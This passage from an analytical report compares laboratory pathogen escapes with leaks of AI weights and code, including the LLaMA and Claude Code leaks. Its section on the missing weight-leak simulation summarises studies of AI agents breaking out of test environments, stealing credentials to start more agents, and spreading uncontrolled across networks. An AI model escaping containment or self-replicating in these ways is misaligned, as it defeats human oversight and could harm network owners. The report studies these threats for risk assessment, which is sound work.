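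The probability of an outbreak also depends on the laboratory's location. With the same response and an R0 below 1.5, an outbreak is three to four times as likely in Paris as in Rotterdam, although the two cities differ little without a response. Merler and colleagues suggest that differences in age structure and household size may explain this. They also found that an outbreak was three to five times less likely from a hypothetical laboratory in rural Wales than from one in London. Location makes the most difference for viruses of low or moderate transmissibility.

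In *The Nosoi commute*, Van Boeckel, Tildesley and colleagues (2013) used maps of population and travel time to count the people living within a 30-minute commute of a laboratory of biosafety level 4, the highest containment level. The total rose from 30 million people in 1990 to a projected 126 million after 2012, or from 0.57 to 1.8 per cent of the world's population. Most of the increase came from new laboratories, which raised the number of sites from 12 to 52, including some still under construction.

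These laboratories also tend to be in the most crowded part of their surroundings. A 30-minute commuting area contained 4.3 times as many people as a 10-minute one, compared with nine times as many if people were spread evenly.

Van Boeckel and colleagues counted people living near laboratories but did not simulate outbreaks, so a fourfold increase in nearby residents does not mean a fourfold increase in risk. They also left out biosafety level 3 laboratories, which number in the thousands and do much of the research on influenza and SARS.

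### Testing laboratory workers

To detect an escape, a laboratory could test its staff routinely instead of waiting for symptoms. Cohen and colleagues simulated routine testing for a virus resembling early SARS-CoV-2, with an R0 of about 2. Their population is a network of 20 laboratory workers and 980 other people. People have eight contacts close enough to infect on average, but a few have many more.

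The researchers varied the number of tests per week from zero to seven, the test's peak sensitivity (the share of infections it detects when it works best) from 50 to 100 per cent, and the delay before isolation from zero to three days. The first positive result triggered daily testing of all laboratory workers. The table gives the probability that one infected worker leads to 50 or more infections within 100 days.

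| Routine tests per week | 50% sensitivity, two-day delay | 80% sensitivity, one-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 42% |
| One | 30% | 20% |
| Two | 24% | 16% |
| Five | 19% | 12% |

Testing once a week rather than not at all lowers the probability of an outbreak by 12 to 22 percentage points, while going from two tests a week to five lowers it by only 4 or 5. On average across the scenarios, each extra day before isolation raises the odds of an outbreak by 15.5 per cent, which cancels the benefit of about 14 percentage points of test sensitivity. A laboratory might therefore do better with a slightly less sensitive test that gives results a day sooner.

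Routine testing would be harder in practice than in the simulations, which assume that tests never give false positives. Testing 20 workers once a week means 1,040 tests a year. If one test in a thousand wrongly came back positive, the laboratory would have about one false alarm a year, or about five if it tested each worker five times a week. Real infections might be much rarer, so staff could stop taking positive results seriously. Cohen and colleagues recommend a confirmatory test before any long isolation.

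### Why the two simulations differ

At an R0 of about 2, the Dutch simulation gives a roughly 80 per cent probability of an outbreak if there is no response. The network simulation gives 42 per cent if there is no routine testing.

The different definitions of an outbreak do not explain this gap. Fifty infections are easier to reach than 1,000, so the lower threshold should make outbreaks more common in the network simulation. That simulation's shorter time limit has little effect, because the large majority of runs had either passed 50 infections or died out by day 100.

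The network's structure is a more likely explanation. In the standard version of such a network with an average of eight contacts, about 72 per cent of people have fewer than eight and a third have only four. A randomly chosen worker is therefore likely to have few people to infect. If the virus doesn't die out first, it later reaches the hubs, the people with many contacts. Cohen and colleagues measured R0 in the second week, when some hubs may already have been infected, so the first worker may infect fewer than two people on average.

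As with superspreading, this unevenness makes chains of infection more likely to die out by chance. In the formula with the dispersion parameter *k*, an R of 2 and a 42 per cent chance of an epidemic correspond to a *k* of about 0.7. With the estimate of 0.1 for the original COVID-19 virus, the chance of an epidemic would be only 11 per cent. If that estimate is right, the network simulation overestimates the risk from a single infected worker, though *k* is hard to measure.

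Self-isolation also plays a part in the gap. In the network simulation, some people with symptoms stay away from others even without a test, whereas the Dutch baseline includes no response. This can make spread more uneven, since people who isolate infect very few others while those without symptoms carry on as usual. It cannot explain the gap by lowering the average number of infections, because the measured R0 of 2 comes from runs that already include self-isolation. The 42 per cent is best understood as the risk with some voluntary caution, and the risk would be higher in a population that took none.

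### How much a response buys

Simulations like these are most useful for comparing responses. A response scales *s*, the probability that the release spreads, in the formula for expected harm. Under the better assumptions, testing five times a week lowers *s* from 42 to 12 per cent, multiplying it by 0.29. If large outbreaks become rarer in the same proportion and remain as severe, the expected harm from spread falls by 71 per cent.

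The benefits of testing and of a public-health response cannot be multiplied together, because both would stop some of the same escapes. But the two measures complement each other, because routine testing improves detection and saves time. Merler and colleagues found that detection among close contacts and the delay before intervention mattered most in contact tracing.

The expected number of infections also depends mainly on the share of escapes that are detected. If 5 per cent of escapes go undetected and each of those infects half the population, undetected escapes add an average of 2.5 per cent of the population per escape. At 15 per cent undetected, the average is 7.5 per cent. A contained escape with three infections adds almost nothing. However, the assumption that undetected escapes meet no response is too pessimistic, because health authorities would notice an epidemic with 200,000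 cases a day even if they never learned its source.

Neither simulation predicts a death toll. One could estimate deaths by multiplying infections by a fatality rate, but a new virus's fatality rate is very uncertain early on and has no obvious connection with how easily the virus spreads. The network simulation also stops at 1,000 people, so it cannot distinguish an outbreak in one town from the start of a pandemic. Of the outbreaks that reached 50 infections, 32 per cent were still growing in the final 20 days.

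The simulations also leave out political hesitation. The Dutch model assumes that authorities close nearly every school within 30 kilometres three days after the first warning, although the typical contained outbreak has only three infections. A real government might wait for more cases, or deny that the laboratory was the source. The model can represent waiting as a longer delay, but it cannot predict how long the delay would last. Merler and colleagues acknowledge that most places could hardly carry out the most demanding measures they discuss.

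### The missing simulation of a weight leak

Searches in October 2026 found no equivalent simulation for leaked weights, which would start with a stolen file and follow the copying, misuse and response. Existing models cover parts of the problem. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026), for example, models how AI agents break out of a test environment, using 100,000 runs for each set of security controls, but it doesn't cover what happens afterwards.

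The closest model based on data about copying is by Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*. They took a formula for how scientific papers gather citations and fitted it to the number of fine-tuned versions of each open-weight model. The formula has one parameter for how soon interest peaks, one for how long it lasts and one for the model's overall appeal. The curve rises and then levels off as interest fades, even if no one removes any copies.

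The fit is good for most models but poor for some whose popularity jumped suddenly. Just 52 of the 4,121 models account for 80 per cent of the fine-tuned versions. The researchers also applied the method to 20 days of download data for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, and predicted 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days, or about one for every six people on Earth. This suggests that early figures are a poor basis for long forecasts. The method does not model a leak, the harm from one or the response to it.

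*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) comes closest to an outbreak model. It describes a population of AI agents that break into computers or steal credentials to start more agents, while defenders shut some of them down. If each agent works alone, the population grows only when agents start new ones faster than defenders shut them down, much as an epidemic grows only when R is above 1. If the agents cooperate, larger groups succeed more often, so the population may shrink when it is below a certain size and grow when it is above it.

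In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, 16 agents succeed in 10 per cent of attempts but need to succeed in 20 per cent to replace their losses. With the assumed benefit from cooperation, the population begins to grow at about 463 agents. Doubling the cooperation parameter lowers this threshold to 86, and halving the parameter raises the threshold to about 13,400. Crawley and Tanaka call their work a toy theory and do not claim precise predictions. The theory counts only running agents, so it does not cover a stolen file on a disk or a person who uses a leaked model for fraud.

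*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates an attack that spreads between AI agents through the material they share. In the simulation, each agent infected early on infects 1.3 to 2.1 others. The attack changes how existing agents behave and does not copy any weights, so it resembles an epidemic more than a leak.

A full simulation of a weight leak would have little data to be checked against. Merler and colleagues had data from the 2009 pandemic, but Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft. The available responses would also differ from those to an escaped pathogen. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out, for example, that OpenAI could not reverse its open release of gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month. A simulated response to public weights would have to rely mainly on better defences and fewer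 new downloads.

Researchers have used written scenarios and role-play to study responses to an AI containment failure. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) uses a scenario in which a state steals the weights of a powerful American model. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four exercises in which participants advised the US president about uncontrolled AI agents spreading through computer networks worldwide. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread that far.

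*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France faced a crisis in two stages. Criminals first misuse a model whose developer the government has publicly backed. An equally capable open-weight model then appears, and the government loses the leverage it had over a single developer. Participants spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, and acting against the developer would have meant admitting their own failure. The exercises give no probabilities, but they show how a government could lose far more than the three days the Dutch simulation allows.

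## What past laboratory escapes did

Real escapes provide a check on the simulations, but the recorded ones are far from a random sample. In their abstract, Dhawan and colleagues describe all 70 incidents in their review as leaks that led to outbreaks in the wider public. That conflicts with their own count of 56 that reached the community, but it shows that such lists tend to include escapes that spread. If a technician catches something at work, recovers at home and infects nobody, the case may never be recorded.

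Reports of accidents inside laboratories suggest that the list leaves out many small escapes. Furmanski (2015), in *The 1977 H1N1 Influenza Virus Reemergence Demonstrated Gain-of-Function Hazards*, notes that American laboratories approved to handle dangerous pathogens reported 96 breaches of containment in 2010, or almost two a week. These breaches stayed inside the buildings, but a worker infected during one can carry the pathogen outside. Klotz and Sylvester cite four undetected or unreported infections among workers at such laboratories between 2004 and 2010.

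The escapes missing from the list could greatly change the estimated share that reached the community. If the list includes every escape that reached the community but only one in twenty of those that did not, the 14 incidents without community cases would represent 280, and the true share would be 17 per cent instead of 80.

The list may also omit large outbreaks that began in a laboratory but were never traced to one. The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed. The New York Times (2026) reports that experts convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) favour an animal source, while the director of the US National Institutes of Health calls a laboratory origin certain.

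Almost all the deaths on the list come from the 1977 influenza, which accounts for over 700,000 of the 702,267 deaths that Dhawan and colleagues counted in an earlier manuscript of their review. On those figures, the mean incident killed about 10,000 people, but the median incident killed nobody, because only 29 of the 70 were fatal. The published version leaves out the totals. The death and infection totals are also inconsistent, because the manuscript's 1,152,189 infections would mean that 61 per cent of infected people died, and the 1977 influenza was mild.

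### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

Counts of the cases and deaths at Sverdlovsk differ. The Soviet figures are 96 cases and 66 deaths. *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting* gives 77 confirmed cases of inhaled anthrax and 68 deaths, from a release that may have contained only a few milligrams of spores. According to Dhawan and colleagues, witnesses spoke of about 105 deaths and one article claimed as many as a thousand.

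Little of the official response addressed the cause. The military alerted senior officers but not the city's officials. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the response included killing more than 100 stray dogs and other animals. The outbreak ended by itself, but new cases appeared for weeks because people became ill about ten days after exposure on average, and some after 43 days. A truthful warning would have given doctors time to treat many of them before symptoms began. Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident thirteen years later.

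The direct harm of a release (*d* in the formula for expected harm) can affect far more people than it did at Sverdlovsk. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and its waste gas carried live *Brucella* to people downwind. The bacterium normally infects livestock. Health officials there found 10,528 cases among 68,571 people tested, though they reported no deaths.

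### SARS in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing

The SARS virus escaped from laboratories six times between August 2003 and April 2004. The first case was a graduate student in Singapore who was working with West Nile virus and did not know the samples also contained the SARS virus. The student had contact with 84 people. The authorities quarantined 25 of them at home, and nobody else became infected.

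In December a military scientist in Taipei found a leaking waste bag. He was in a hurry to travel and disinfected the spill inadequately, then flew to a conference in Singapore. According to early reports, 95 of his contacts were quarantined, while WHO investigators counted 74. Dhawan and colleagues mention no further infections.

The other four escapes came from one institute in Beijing. Two students there caught the virus separately in February 2004 and infected nobody. A third student fell ill in March. She did not work with the virus, and nobody knows exactly how she caught it. She took a train home while ill. Her mother caught SARS and died, and a nurse who caught it from the student infected five more people. A postdoctoral researcher at the institute caught the virus independently in April. The official count of people quarantined was 747, and unofficial counts exceed a thousand.

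The third student's outbreak reached eight people, including her, over three generations, with her as the first. Altogether, six infected laboratory workers led to 13 cases, including their own, and one death. The average was 2.2 cases per escape, which corresponds to an R of about 0.54 in the formula 1/(1 − R), far below the 3 at the top of the range for uncontrolled SARS. Six escapes are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that isolation and quarantine worked.

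Chance also helped limit the spread. Officials did not formally identify the two students infected in February until May, through antibody tests, yet neither had passed the virus on. Five of the six infected workers infected nobody, which fits a pattern where some people spread the virus much more than others better than one where everyone spreads it equally, even allowing for early isolation.

### Foot-and-mouth disease from Pirbright

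Foot-and-mouth disease affects cattle, sheep and pigs and only rarely makes people ill. In July 2007 the virus leaked from a damaged waste pipe at Pirbright, in southern England, where a vaccine factory and a government-authorised research institute shared a site. Construction vehicles appear to have carried contaminated mud towards nearby farms on their tyres. Genetic analysis dates the escape to between 13 and 26 July. The United Kingdom reported an outbreak on 3 August, 8 to 21 days later.

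The virus infected 278 animals at eight premises. The authorities culled 1,578 animals, and estimated losses were £200 million. That is about £127,000 per animal culled, so most of the losses must have come from something other than the cull, probably restrictions on trade and livestock movement.

After the first two farms, officials thought the outbreak was over, lifted the restrictions and relaxed their surveillance. They had missed an infected farm, which restarted the outbreak in mid-September. Six farms made up this second cluster. The outbreak was not self-limiting in the sense used here, because it ended only after the authorities had found the remaining infected herds. Similarly, recalling a leaked file fails if even one copy is out of reach.

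Dhawan and colleagues give an R0 of about 15 for this outbreak, compared with about 4 for a much larger British outbreak in 2001. An R0 of 15 between farms is hard to reconcile with only eight infected premises, so the figure is a doubtful guide to how far the virus would have spread without a response. Sparse livestock in the area helped to contain the outbreak, as did the power to kill every exposed animal, which no government could use against a human disease.

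### Venezuelan equine encephalitis in 1995

Venezuelan equine encephalitis is a viral disease that mosquitoes carry between horses, donkeys and people. In April 1995 vets in the Venezuelan state of Falcón noticed horses dying. The disease spread west, and by September and October there were large numbers of cases in the Colombian state of La Guajira. At least 100,000 people fell ill and about 300 died.

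The main evidence for a laboratory origin is that the virus had hardly changed in three decades. It matched a 1963 strain that a local laboratory used to make diagnostic reagents, and tests had previously found live virus in one such preparation. Related viruses normally change 2 to 4 of every 10,000 genetic letters a year, or roughly 0.6 to 1.3 per cent over 32 years, whereas a virus stored in a freezer would not change at all.

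Later outbreaks weakened this argument. Between 2000 and 2003, nearly the same virus caused disease in Venezuela again, far from any laboratory known to work with it, and it had evolved about ten times more slowly than expected. If the virus can stay almost unchanged in nature for five years, it might also have done so before 1995. The researchers who had proposed a laboratory escape reconsidered, but nobody has found a natural mechanism to explain the slow change. Dhawan and colleagues are also inconsistent about the geography, saying in one passage that no laboratories were close to where the outbreak began and in another that laboratories near the outbreak used the strain. A laboratory origin is likely but unproven.

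Colombian authorities responded by controlling mosquitoes, vaccinating horses and restricting animal movement. Dhawan and colleagues credit these measures with preventing wider spread, although heavy rain had increased the number of mosquitoes. It is unclear how much of the decline the response caused. If the virus did come from a laboratory, its return in 2000 suggests that the release had not ended. Field studies have found no animal population that harbours it.

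### The influenza of 1977

H1N1 influenza disappeared from people in 1957, when a different influenza virus, H2N2, replaced it. In May 1977 scientists isolated H1N1 again in three parts of northeast China at almost the same time. It spread through the Soviet Union and then around the world, mainly among people under about 25, who had never encountered it. Most older people had been exposed to the virus before 1957 and had some immunity. At the US Air Force Academy, 3,280 cadets, 76 per cent of the total, fell ill within nine days.

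*The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* (Rozo and Gronvall, 2015) reports that a surface protein of the 1977 virus was more than 98 per cent identical to that of strains from around 1950. A virus that had circulated unnoticed in people for two decades should have changed far more. *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* considers whether the virus might instead have lain dormant in someone's body, but influenza has no known dormant phase. The most plausible explanation is therefore that the virus had been stored in a freezer.

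Many of the 1977 samples also grew poorly at higher temperatures. Scientists select for this property when they weaken a virus for a live vaccine, and it usually appears only after repeated growth in a laboratory. In a 2026 study in *Cell*, researchers compared the genetic history of viruses from seven outbreaks. Only the 1977 virus had a pattern of mutations like that of viruses grown in laboratories, The New York Times reports. James Lloyd-Smith, a disease ecologist, cautioned that the available samples capture only a fraction of a virus's evolution.

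### Laboratory accident or vaccine trial

How the virus got out is more contested. In early 1976 a different H1N1 virus, from pigs, broke out at Fort Dix, an American army base. One soldier died, and *How an accidental virus release triggered 1977's 'Russian flu'* (Burke, 2024) reports that over 200 other recruits caught the virus without needing hospital treatment. The US government began a national vaccination programme, and other countries started their own H1N1 research. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* reports that experts at a WHO meeting that April urged extreme caution with live H1N1 vaccines because they might spread.

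Burke and Schleunes (2024), in *A Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Pandemic*, argue that fear of an H1N1 pandemic led to one when researchers thawed old H1N1 strains as part of an emergency effort and the virus escaped by accident. They point to a disclosure by China's leading influenza virologist that the Chinese military had run large H1N1 vaccine studies in 1976.

Rozo and Gronvall think a vaccine trial is more likely than a single laboratory accident. They cite a private message in which C. M. Chu, a prominent Chinese virologist, described trials that exposed several thousand military recruits to live H1N1. A trial would also explain why the virus turned up in three places at once. The WHO ruled out a laboratory accident at the time, but mainly because Soviet and Chinese laboratories said they had never kept H1N1 or had not worked with it for a long time.

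Gronvall takes the new genetic study as further evidence for a failed vaccine. The mutations are weaker evidence for this than for the virus's laboratory origin, because a virus grown for a vaccine would carry them whether it got out through a technician or a recruit. Furmanski considers the distinction unimportant because, either way, a virus left a laboratory by accident and caused a global epidemic. Rozo and Gronvall maintain that a laboratory accident has probably never caused a global epidemic.

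Whether the 1977 release began with one infected technician or a trial matters for estimating *s*, the probability that a release spreads. One infected technician may well fail to start an epidemic, but if a trial infected a thousand recruits who then mixed with other people, at least one chain of infection would almost certainly continue. If 1977 was a trial, it is weak evidence of how often one infected technician would start an epidemic, though it is still good evidence of what happens after a virus has spread.

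### The deaths in 1977 and the 32 years afterwards

Estimates of the death toll vary by a factor of about three. The highest in common use is around 700,000, which the World Economic Forum's *The Spanish flu and the global impact of the largest influenza pandemic* (2020) attributes to Michaelis and colleagues. Rozo and Gronvall cite a study of American records that found about 5 deaths per 100,000 people. They give a rate of 6 per 100,000 for ordinary seasonal influenza. A rate of 5 per 100,000 would mean 210,000 deaths in a world population of about 4.2 billion. The true figure could be higher, since many people lived in countries with much worse medical care than the United States.

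It is also uncertain how many of the deaths were marginal harm, because another influenza virus, H3N2, was already circulating and may have caused some of them. Dhawan and colleagues place most of the excess deaths among older people, whom H1N1 largely spared.

The returned H1N1 virus kept circulating after its first wave. Earlier pandemic influenza viruses had replaced the strain before them, but this one circulated alongside H3N2, as *Adaptation of influenza viruses to human airway receptors* describes, for reasons that remain unclear. It kept changing enough to reinfect people. *Animal models for the risk assessment of viral pandemic potential* dates the end of this seasonal circulation to the arrival of a new pandemic H1N1 virus in 2009, 32 years after the release.

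The virus could easily have done more harm in those later years than in the first wave. Seasonal influenza caused an average of 389,000 respiratory deaths a year worldwide between 2002 and 2011, according to an estimate cited by Our World in Data. If the returned H1N1 had caused a tenth of that number each year, the total over 32 years would be about 1.2 million. The one-tenth share is only illustrative, and the marginal harm might be much smaller because some of the people who caught H1N1 would otherwise have caught H3N2. But a calculation that stops at the end of the first wave sets *T* to about one year when it should be 32.

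The 1977 release was self-limiting only in the short term. Immunity ended each wave, but the lineage survived, and nobody could recall the virus. It stopped circulating because the 2009 virus replaced it, much as a freely available rival could make a leaked model obsolete. The replacement brought little benefit, since the 2009 virus killed 230,000 people, according to The New York Times.

### Why some escapes stayed small

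The table compares features that could explain why some outbreaks were much easier to contain than others. It leaves out the anthrax, which needed no containment after the release.

| Release | Early signs of infection | Existing immunity | What ended the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2003–04 | Serious illness, few silent infections | Almost none | Isolation, quarantine and chance |
| Foot-and-mouth, 2007 | Sick cattle on monitored farms | Little | Killing exposed herds |
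| Equine encephalitis, 1995 | Dying horses, then fever in people | Few horses vaccinated | Unclear; control measures helped |
| Influenza, 1977 | Mild illness, easily mistaken for ordinary flu | Common in older people | Immunity ended waves; a new virus replaced the lineage |

Transmissibility only partly explains how far these pathogens spread. SARS probably had a higher R0 than the 1977 influenza, yet it stopped after 13 cases. People with SARS were much easier to find because they usually became seriously ill, and infections without symptoms were rare. Officials can isolate people who become noticeably ill before they infect many others. This is much harder with influenza, which often causes no symptoms.

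The time taken to recognize each escape differed just as much. British authorities knew about the foot-and-mouth outbreak within three weeks of the leak. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences and Their Likely Origin* reports that genetic differences between samples place the influenza release about a year before anyone detected the virus in 1977. Soviet officials informed the WHO only months after the first Chinese samples. By then, a response like the one in the Dutch simulation would have come far too late.

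Immunity in 1977 probably reduced deaths more than it reduced spread. It protected older people, who are most likely to die of influenza, while schools, colleges and barracks were full of young people with no protection. A population can therefore have substantial immunity overall and still sustain an epidemic in the groups that mix most.

Five well-known cases cannot show how much each factor contributed, particularly as the influenza virus had several advantages at once and may have started from thousands of infections. Still, the best chance of control comes before anyone is infected. In 2005, laboratories in 18 countries received H2N2 influenza by mistake in routine test kits. Most people born after 1968 had no immunity to it. US health officials and the WHO told the laboratories to destroy the samples, which was feasible because the virus was still in labelled containers at known addresses.

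## What happened to leaked and freely copied models and code

The laboratories that received H2N2 influenza by mistake could destroy it because health officials knew where every sample had gone. For about a week in early 2023, Meta similarly had, in principle, a list of everyone who held the weights of LLaMA, its family of language models. It announced LLaMA on 24 February and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. Meta decided on each application separately, and its licence ruled out commercial use.

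### The LLaMA leak

According to *Runaway LLaMA*, a link to the complete package appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board, a week after LLaMA was announced. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people download pieces of a file from one another and pass on the pieces they already have. BitTorrent needs no central server that a company could shut down, so closing a single website would not have stopped the copying, even at the start.

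The package contained four models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, they would take up about 236 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in just over half an hour. The smallest would need 14 gigabytes and could run on a good home computer. LLaMA outperformed GPT-3, an OpenAI model whose weights had never been public, on all 20 tasks in Meta's tests.

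Users soon put LLaMA on GitHub, a site for sharing computer code, and on Hugging Face. Meta filed removal requests, as Vice also reported at the time. These requests could get copies removed from cooperative websites but not from the disks of BitTorrent users. Meta does not appear to have published how many copies it removed.

On 6 June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak of the company's model. In the letter, included in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023) from Hawley's office, they called the model's protections "seemingly minimal" and argued that Meta should have expected it to spread. They asked how many researchers had received the weights, what Meta had done since the leak to trace the model's distribution and use, and for any takedown notices. A simulation of the leak would need much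 the same information, because it would have to start with the number of holders and the rate at which copies were removed.

The letter contains little evidence of harm in the first three months. The senators said people had used LLaMA to generate profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, but they described most of the abuse they feared as a future possibility. They also reported that, when asked for a note from someone posing as a son who needed money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA wrote it. This shows that LLaMA lacked a safeguard, but not that anyone lost money.

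Alpaca, the best-known early derivative in the letter, was a chatbot that Stanford researchers built from LLaMA. It went offline shortly after its release because it gave incorrect and troubling answers. Meta had meant to approve university researchers for access to LLaMA, so Alpaca might well have existed without the leak. After the chatbot closed, other people could still fine-tune copies of LLaMA in the same way.

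In July 2023, less than five months after the leak, Meta released a better model, Llama 2, to users who accepted its licence. Llama 3 followed in April 2024. After Llama 2, the leaked weights gave their holders little that they could not get legally. The parity date came early because Meta chose to publish. If a company kept its models closed, a stolen model would stay useful until a competitor made it obsolete, so the LLaMA leak was probably a mild one.

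### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included a debugging file in a routine update to Claude Code, its programming assistant. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage, where anyone could download the program's source code. The archive contained nearly 2,000 files. A post that purported to link to the code drew more than 30 million views, according to Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* (2026).

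The leaked code was the "harness" of Anthropic's AI coding tool, the software that controls how the model uses other programs and sets rules for its behaviour (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). The leak did not include Claude's weights, and a harness can do nothing without a model. Ball (2026), in *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction*, nevertheless considers the harness among the most sensitive material the company could have released by accident, because competitors could use it to improve their own products.

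| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | An early version of Claude Code exposes its source code, and Anthropic later takes it down |
| 31 March 2026, morning | A user finds the code in version 2.1.88 |
| Within hours | Other users mirror it on GitHub, and a developer translates it into another programming language |
| 31 March, evening | GitHub receives Anthropic's takedown notice and disables about 8,100 repositories |
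| Soon afterwards | Anthropic reduces the notice to one repository and 96 forks |
| 14 April | The translated version is still online and under active development |

Anthropic sent its notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law that protects hosting companies from liability if they promptly remove material after a copyright complaint. The French article *Anthropic affirme que son avis DMCA visant à lutter contre la diffusion* reports that the notice concerned one user's repository, the online folder that holds a project's code, and about 100 specific forks, which are other users' copies that GitHub keeps linked to the original.

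GitHub instead disabled the whole network of linked repositories. An Anthropic spokesperson said the repository in question was connected to the company's own public one, which many developers had legitimately forked. Some complained of losing access to projects that contained no leaked code. Anthropic withdrew most of the notice, and GitHub restored the projects it had wrongly disabled.

The final list of 97 repositories is about 1.2 per cent of the original 8,100. Several accounts still give the larger number as a count of leaked copies. For example, Freire (2026) writes in *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright* that the requests removed over 8,000 copies. If the final list is right, that overstates the number removed by a factor of about 80. The 8,100 figure does not measure how far the code spread, although GitHub had more than 97 copies because the notice missed some.

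### What the takedown could not reach

Several copies remained easy to find on GitHub after the takedown. Others appeared on Codeberg, a code-sharing site based in Germany, where the DMCA does not directly apply. Anthropic might still have been able to get these copies removed under German copyright law, but it would have had to make a separate request, and someone could have moved the code again in the meantime.

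This fits the earlier point that copies are not independent. GitHub could disable thousands of repositories at once because it hosted them all and had recorded the links between them. The copies on Codeberg were outside that group, and any one of them was enough to make a recall fail.

A translated version of the program created a harder problem for Anthropic. According to Freire, a developer used an AI tool to rewrite the entire program in Python, another programming language, and published the result before sunrise. It received 100,000 stars on GitHub in a day. Users add stars to bookmark projects they like, so the total measures attention, not the number of copies.

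The accounts disagree about whether the takedown prompted the rewriting. Freire dates the Python version to before GitHub could process the requests, while Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026) places a rewrite in other languages after the requests. The two accounts may describe different stages of the same project. The programmer in Slashdot's account wanted to keep the information available without risking a takedown. The prospect of removal therefore gave at least one person a reason to make a version that would be harder to remove, but one case can't show how often this happens.

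It is unclear whether copyright law covers such a rewrite. Freire notes that AI reportedly wrote 90 per cent of the original code, and that American law protects only works by human authors. Anthropic's claim to the original may therefore be weaker than usual, and a version that performs the same functions with different code is even harder to challenge. Weights could raise a similar question, because a training program, not a person, sets their values.

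A host that searches only for exact copies of the original file would also miss fine-tuned versions, because fine-tuning changes the weights. The host could compare the weights directly, but this takes much more work than matching a file's digital fingerprint.

Removing every copy of the code would not have undone the leak. Axios reports that the code showed dozens of features Anthropic had built but not yet released. Competitors who had read about these plans would still know them after deleting the files. Weights are different because nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers. A person has to run the model to benefit from it, so deleting their copy would end most of the benefit.

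The two kinds of leak also differ in size. APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* puts the leaked file at 59.8 megabytes. Kimi K3's weights are about 26,000 times as large. Anyone with an ordinary laptop could save, read and republish Claude Code at almost no cost, so the speed at which it spread is a poor guide to how fast a frontier model would spread.

### Access to a model on its developer's servers

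People can gain access to a model without obtaining its weights, as unauthorised users did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered as a hosted service. Anthropic still held the weights and could cut off the access, so this was a security failure but not a release in the sense used here.

Cutting off access stops further use of the model, but users keep whatever it has already produced. The developer therefore has some control over *T* in the risk formula.

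A hosted service also lets the developer see misuse by people with legitimate accounts. CBS News reports that Anthropic found people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The company banned and reported the accounts, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. If a copy were running on someone else's machine, the developer might not learn of misuse until it had caused damage.

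A developer can close an account only after noticing the misuse, and the user may then open another. But each attempt gives the developer another chance to detect the user, whereas someone with a copy of the weights can experiment for months without anyone watching.

### Families of open-weight models

Leaks of weights are too rare to show how copies usually develop, but people have copied and changed open-weight models many thousands of times. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Users who upload a derivative can record which model they made it from, and the researchers used these records to build family trees.

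One family tree starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 146 derivatives over five generations. The original has 18 direct descendants. Five are fine-tuned models and the other 13 are quantised versions, which store each number with fewer bits to take up less space and run on cheaper hardware. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have descendants of their own.

Most other families are similarly broad and shallow, although some lineages reach nearly 40 generations. In the fine-tuning data, 191,072 models have a recorded parent. Of these, 40,922 (21 per cent) have a parent that is itself a fine-tuned model, and only 10,965 (6 per cent) are three or more steps from the original.

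By the date of the snapshot, each fine-tuned model had led to an average of 0.21 further ones, a figure roughly comparable to an infection's R. An infection with an R of 0.21 would usually disappear after a generation or two, but model families keep growing because the original stays available and most developers start from it rather than from someone else's version. The average will probably rise, since recent models had little time to acquire descendants.

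About four fifths of the fine-tuned models came directly from the original, which suggests that removing a leaked original from the main hosting sites early could prevent many derivatives. After a few weeks the benefit would be much smaller, because developers could get the same file from a mirror. The family trees do not count mirrors, so it is hard to say how quickly the benefit would shrink.

Many model downloads are of derivatives. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), fine-tuned models account for 21 per cent of Hugging Face downloads, models with additional general training for 16 per cent, quantised models for 4 per cent, and models that developers had changed two or more times for 7 per cent. If a leaked model followed the same pattern, blocking only exact copies would not stop a large share of its use.

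The ten largest model families in Laufer and colleagues' data grew slowly at first, then rapidly, before levelling off. The growth curve that Bhandari and colleagues fitted to fine-tuned models has the same general shape.

Some legal conditions disappear as developers build new models from existing ones. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that the child's licence differed from the parent's in 15 per cent of pairs. The changes were mostly from restrictive to permissive licences. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to include its terms, which forbid certain uses. Developers of Gemma derivatives who chose another licence most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which forbids those uses.

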